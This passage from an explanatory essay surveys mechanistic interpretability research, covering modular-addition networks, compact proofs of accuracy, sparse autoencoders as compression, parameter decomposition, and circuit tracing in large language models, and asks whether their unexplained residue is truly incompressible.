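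A page of trigonometry explains the network's mechanism, completely or very nearly so, even though the network has about 227,000 weights. But this isn't a counterexample to the opacity claim, which concerns programs that nobody can shorten, because the network was far longer than it needed to be. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is shorter than the trigonometric method, but it doesn't describe how the network gets its answers. So finding the shortest program for a behaviour can leave the mechanism unexplained.

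The network was trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network built the trigonometric method alongside its memorised answers, and afterwards weight decay removed the memorised part. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalised. In this case, pressure towards simplicity made the network *more* readable, as Queloz and Beckmann would expect.

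### Different runs, different methods

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that, with different training settings, a network can learn the same task without using the clock method described above. Its method, which they called the pizza, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies in the direction halfway between the points, which is enough to work out the sum. But the average moves towards the centre as the points get further apart, and if they are exactly opposite, it has no direction. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies.

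Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. It argues that all these solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies as a kind of lottery that depends on the random weights at the start of training.

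This looks like Baum's example of crystals, where each cooling produces a different but equally good patchwork. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that behaves the same way. But the networks have much in common, so someone who has understood the clock has a good idea of what to look for in the next network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used that knowledge to study networks trained on other operations with a similar structure.

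### Proofs as a test of understanding

An explanation of a network can sound convincing and still miss part of what the network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should allow a short proof and a guaranteed minimum close to the network's true accuracy.

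Researchers trained 151 networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all of them use much the same method. An attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions, gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies what it attends to. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 40, the 50 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as the 40, so the head copies 50.

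The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. Each is a calculation on the weights whose result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The table shows four of them, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
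| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy checks only certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers. Because of how these networks combine information, a network that is right on those must also be right on the full sequence. The third strategy avoids checking even the simpler sequences one by one, because the explanation implies that the smaller numbers hardly matter.

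Understanding the network made the proof about 70 million times shorter, but the guarantee fell from 99.9% to 70.2%. Part of that drop came from inaccuracies in the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention more closely followed the simple rule of giving larger numbers more weight.

The rest of the loss comes from how the proof handled the table of attention scores, which is the product of four matrices. Each matrix is close to a very simple one, with a small remainder that looks like noise. In the actual network, these remainders add little error when multiplied together. But Gross and colleagues had no explanation for that, so a proof that simplified each matrix separately had to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee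 worthless.

They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, even this tiny network, whose mechanism is clear, resists explanation when we want a guarantee of its accuracy. Assuming that the remainders behave like random noise would still allow a good prediction of the accuracy, and the paper suggests relaxing the proofs in roughly this way. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, has the same hope for explanations that fall short of proof.

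*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. For now, they only work on very small networks.

### Making the explanation short

Several research groups treat interpretability as a search for the shortest description of what a network does, assuming that this description will also be readable.

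The first target was the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a network's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. GPT-2 has 768 of them for each token at a given layer, and most mean nothing by themselves. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these 768 numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of *features*. Ideally each feature corresponds to a concept, such as "French text". The autoencoder is called sparse because it uses few features at a time, which its designers usually reward during training.

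Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the number of bits it takes to send the activations in this form. This is at most about

(number of active features) × (B + log₂ D),

where D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for the strength of each active feature. For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, one could give every possible text of 128 tokens its own dictionary entry, so that only one feature is ever active. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but its own formula gives about 2,006. In both cases the ordinary autoencoder wins, though the comparison flatters it, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

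The sparsest set of features does not always give the shortest description. Suppose half of all objects are red, half are big, and the two properties are independent. With one feature for "red" and one for "big", an average of one feature is active per object, and it takes 2 bits to record which ones. With three features instead, for "red and big", "red only" and "big only", the average drops to 0.75, but coding each feature separately takes 2.43 bits. The two-feature set therefore gives the shorter description, and it is also how most people would describe the objects.

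Ayonrinde and his colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They compared equally accurate autoencoders and picked the one with the shortest description. Its features looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. The features of sparser autoencoders looked like whole digits from the data, and those of denser ones looked like dots or smudges.

In this case, the shortest description was also the most readable, contrary to what the opacity claim would suggest. But besides shortness, the paper requires that a reader be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active, since nobody could keep track of all the combinations. The result is also only a partial explanation, because it describes what a network represents and not how it computes those representations.

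### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for the computation in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum of components, each with as many numbers as the network itself. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, then removing it should change the answer to a question about the sky and leave other answers alone. Their method minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

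- the difference between the sum of the components and the original weights
- the error in the output when only the few most relevant components are active
- the complexity of the active components, measured roughly by how many independent directions they use.

Together these stand in for the length of a description of the mechanisms used on each input.

The researchers tested the method on toy networks where they knew the right answer. One network compresses 40 input features into 10 numbers and then recovers them. The method's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1, but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so most neurons take part in several functions. The method also separated these functions, although some components mixed two of them, and this happened more often when the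 functions were spread over two layers.

Storing a full copy of the weights for every component takes far too much memory in a large network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A small extra network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, the pieces estimated to be unimportant are scaled down by random amounts. Training minimises the resulting error, the estimated importance of the pieces, and the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

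*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the next version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2. The previous version only switched off unimportant pieces at random. This one also uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch them off. An explanation that passes this test can't depend on errors that happen to cancel.

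Researchers who split a language model into pieces found about 10,000 in use, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. Many have a recognisable role. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to words such as "and" and "or". A pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads at once, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what the pair does. The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between words like "his" and "her", and changed how it predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

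These are explanations of behaviours and a partial list of parts. The list as a whole is no shorter than the network. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices they came from. The account of a single token is short, needing less than 3% as many numbers as those matrices. So an explanation can help in practice without compressing the program, because the reader needs only a little of it at a time.

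A good deal is still missing. With only the pieces that matter for each token, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, its predictions still somewhat resemble the original's, but after 160 steps there is little resemblance. In a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. They also say their adversarial test casts doubt on most of the subnetworks that other methods have found.

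### Large language models

Researchers have explained individual behaviours of large models, but their explanations have large gaps. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, then mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas, which lead to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does rely, at least in part, on identifying the state first. But the team reported that their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful maps covered a small fraction of what the model was doing.

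One reason is that the substitute is inexact. Even if it explains 93% of the variation in the activations, the missing 7% may contain things the model needs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted no better than a version trained with a tenth of the computing power. Removing the unexplained part improved predictions in the modular addition network but seriously damaged them in GPT-4, so the unexplained part of GPT-4's activations can't be just noise.

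#### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights in OpenAI's experimental models to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss, and removing the circuits badly damaged the sparse models' performance on the tasks.

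For example, researchers have traced one circuit from input to output. It closes quoted text in a computer program with the same mark that opened it. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies that type to the end of the text.

OpenAI estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, and nobody has shown that the approach works for models anywhere near the size of commercial ones. Gao and his colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the two. If this works well, the readable sparse model could help explain the dense one.

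*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can explain a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights individually, far more than in a dense model. In dense models, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

This gives Baum's suspicion some support. A dense network gets more ability from the same computing power by using each weight for many purposes, and this reuse also makes it hard to read. But the sparse circuits show that the behaviours don't require such entanglement. A network can produce the same behaviours in a much more readable form if it uses more computing power.

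#### What a model is ready to say

The newest work on large models looks for the concepts a model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each internal number changes each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it later mentions them.

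The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places it in a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could no longer do more demanding reasoning.

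This helps someone check a model's reasons against its internal workings, because it reveals some intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. But most of the computation happens outside the J-space, and knowing that "France" is active doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

### What the residue could be

Much of the computation in every language model so far remains unexplained. This part may be incompressible, because a model that has learned millions of unrelated facts has to store them somewhere, and no method will reduce them to a few equations. It is also possible that today's tools are poor, and that a better one would find structure where we now see only error.

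The experiments give more support to the second reading. On the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of transcoder, the tool Anthropic used for its circuits. When each method had its usual training, theirs lost less predictive ability for the same number of active parts, but the advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods for the same objectives. When they varied the number of pieces available to their method by a factor of eight, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders kept filling larger dictionaries with narrower features. This suggests some of the apparent complexity comes from the tool. Quantisation also still shrinks trained networks considerably, so nobody has come close to showing that what remains in them is incompressible.

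Yet the first reading must be partly right, because a model that can recite arbitrary names, dates and numbers must store at least as many bits as those facts contain. It is still unclear what share of the residue they account for.

Researchers could test how much of the unexplained part of a network is truly incompressible by planting a known amount of arbitrary information in one. They could train a language model on text from a simple, known grammar, together with a made-up telephone directory of 100,000 random seven-digit numbers. Once the model has learned the directory perfectly, any full description of what it knows needs about 2.3 million bits for the numbers alone. The researchers would then explain as much of the model as they can and measure how many more bits they must add to restore its original performance. If the result is close to 2.3 million, their tools have found nearly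 all the structure in the model. If it is 50 million, most of the residue is due to the tools, or to accidents of training that a different network could have avoided. Researchers already test parameter decomposition on toy networks whose workings are known in advance, but those networks contain no large store of arbitrary facts.

Nobody knows the true number of bits for ordinary text, so researchers would have to watch how the residue changes as tools improve. If it keeps shrinking with each new method, the earlier tools were inadequate. If very different methods all stop at the same level, and file compression of the network stops there too, the first reading becomes much more likely, though Chaitin's theorem means it could never be certain.

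Even an incompressible residue could be readable, as the telephone directory shows. If researchers could divide the residue into separate entries, so that changing one entry changed only one fact, the model would be large but readable. The opacity claim requires the residue to be both incompressible and entangled, meaning that every part affects many behaviours in ways nobody can foresee. Researchers could test for this by predicting what will happen when they change parts of the residue they haven't touched before, then making the changes. If their predictions kept failing, even with tools that had passed the planted test, that would be evidence for Baum's worry.
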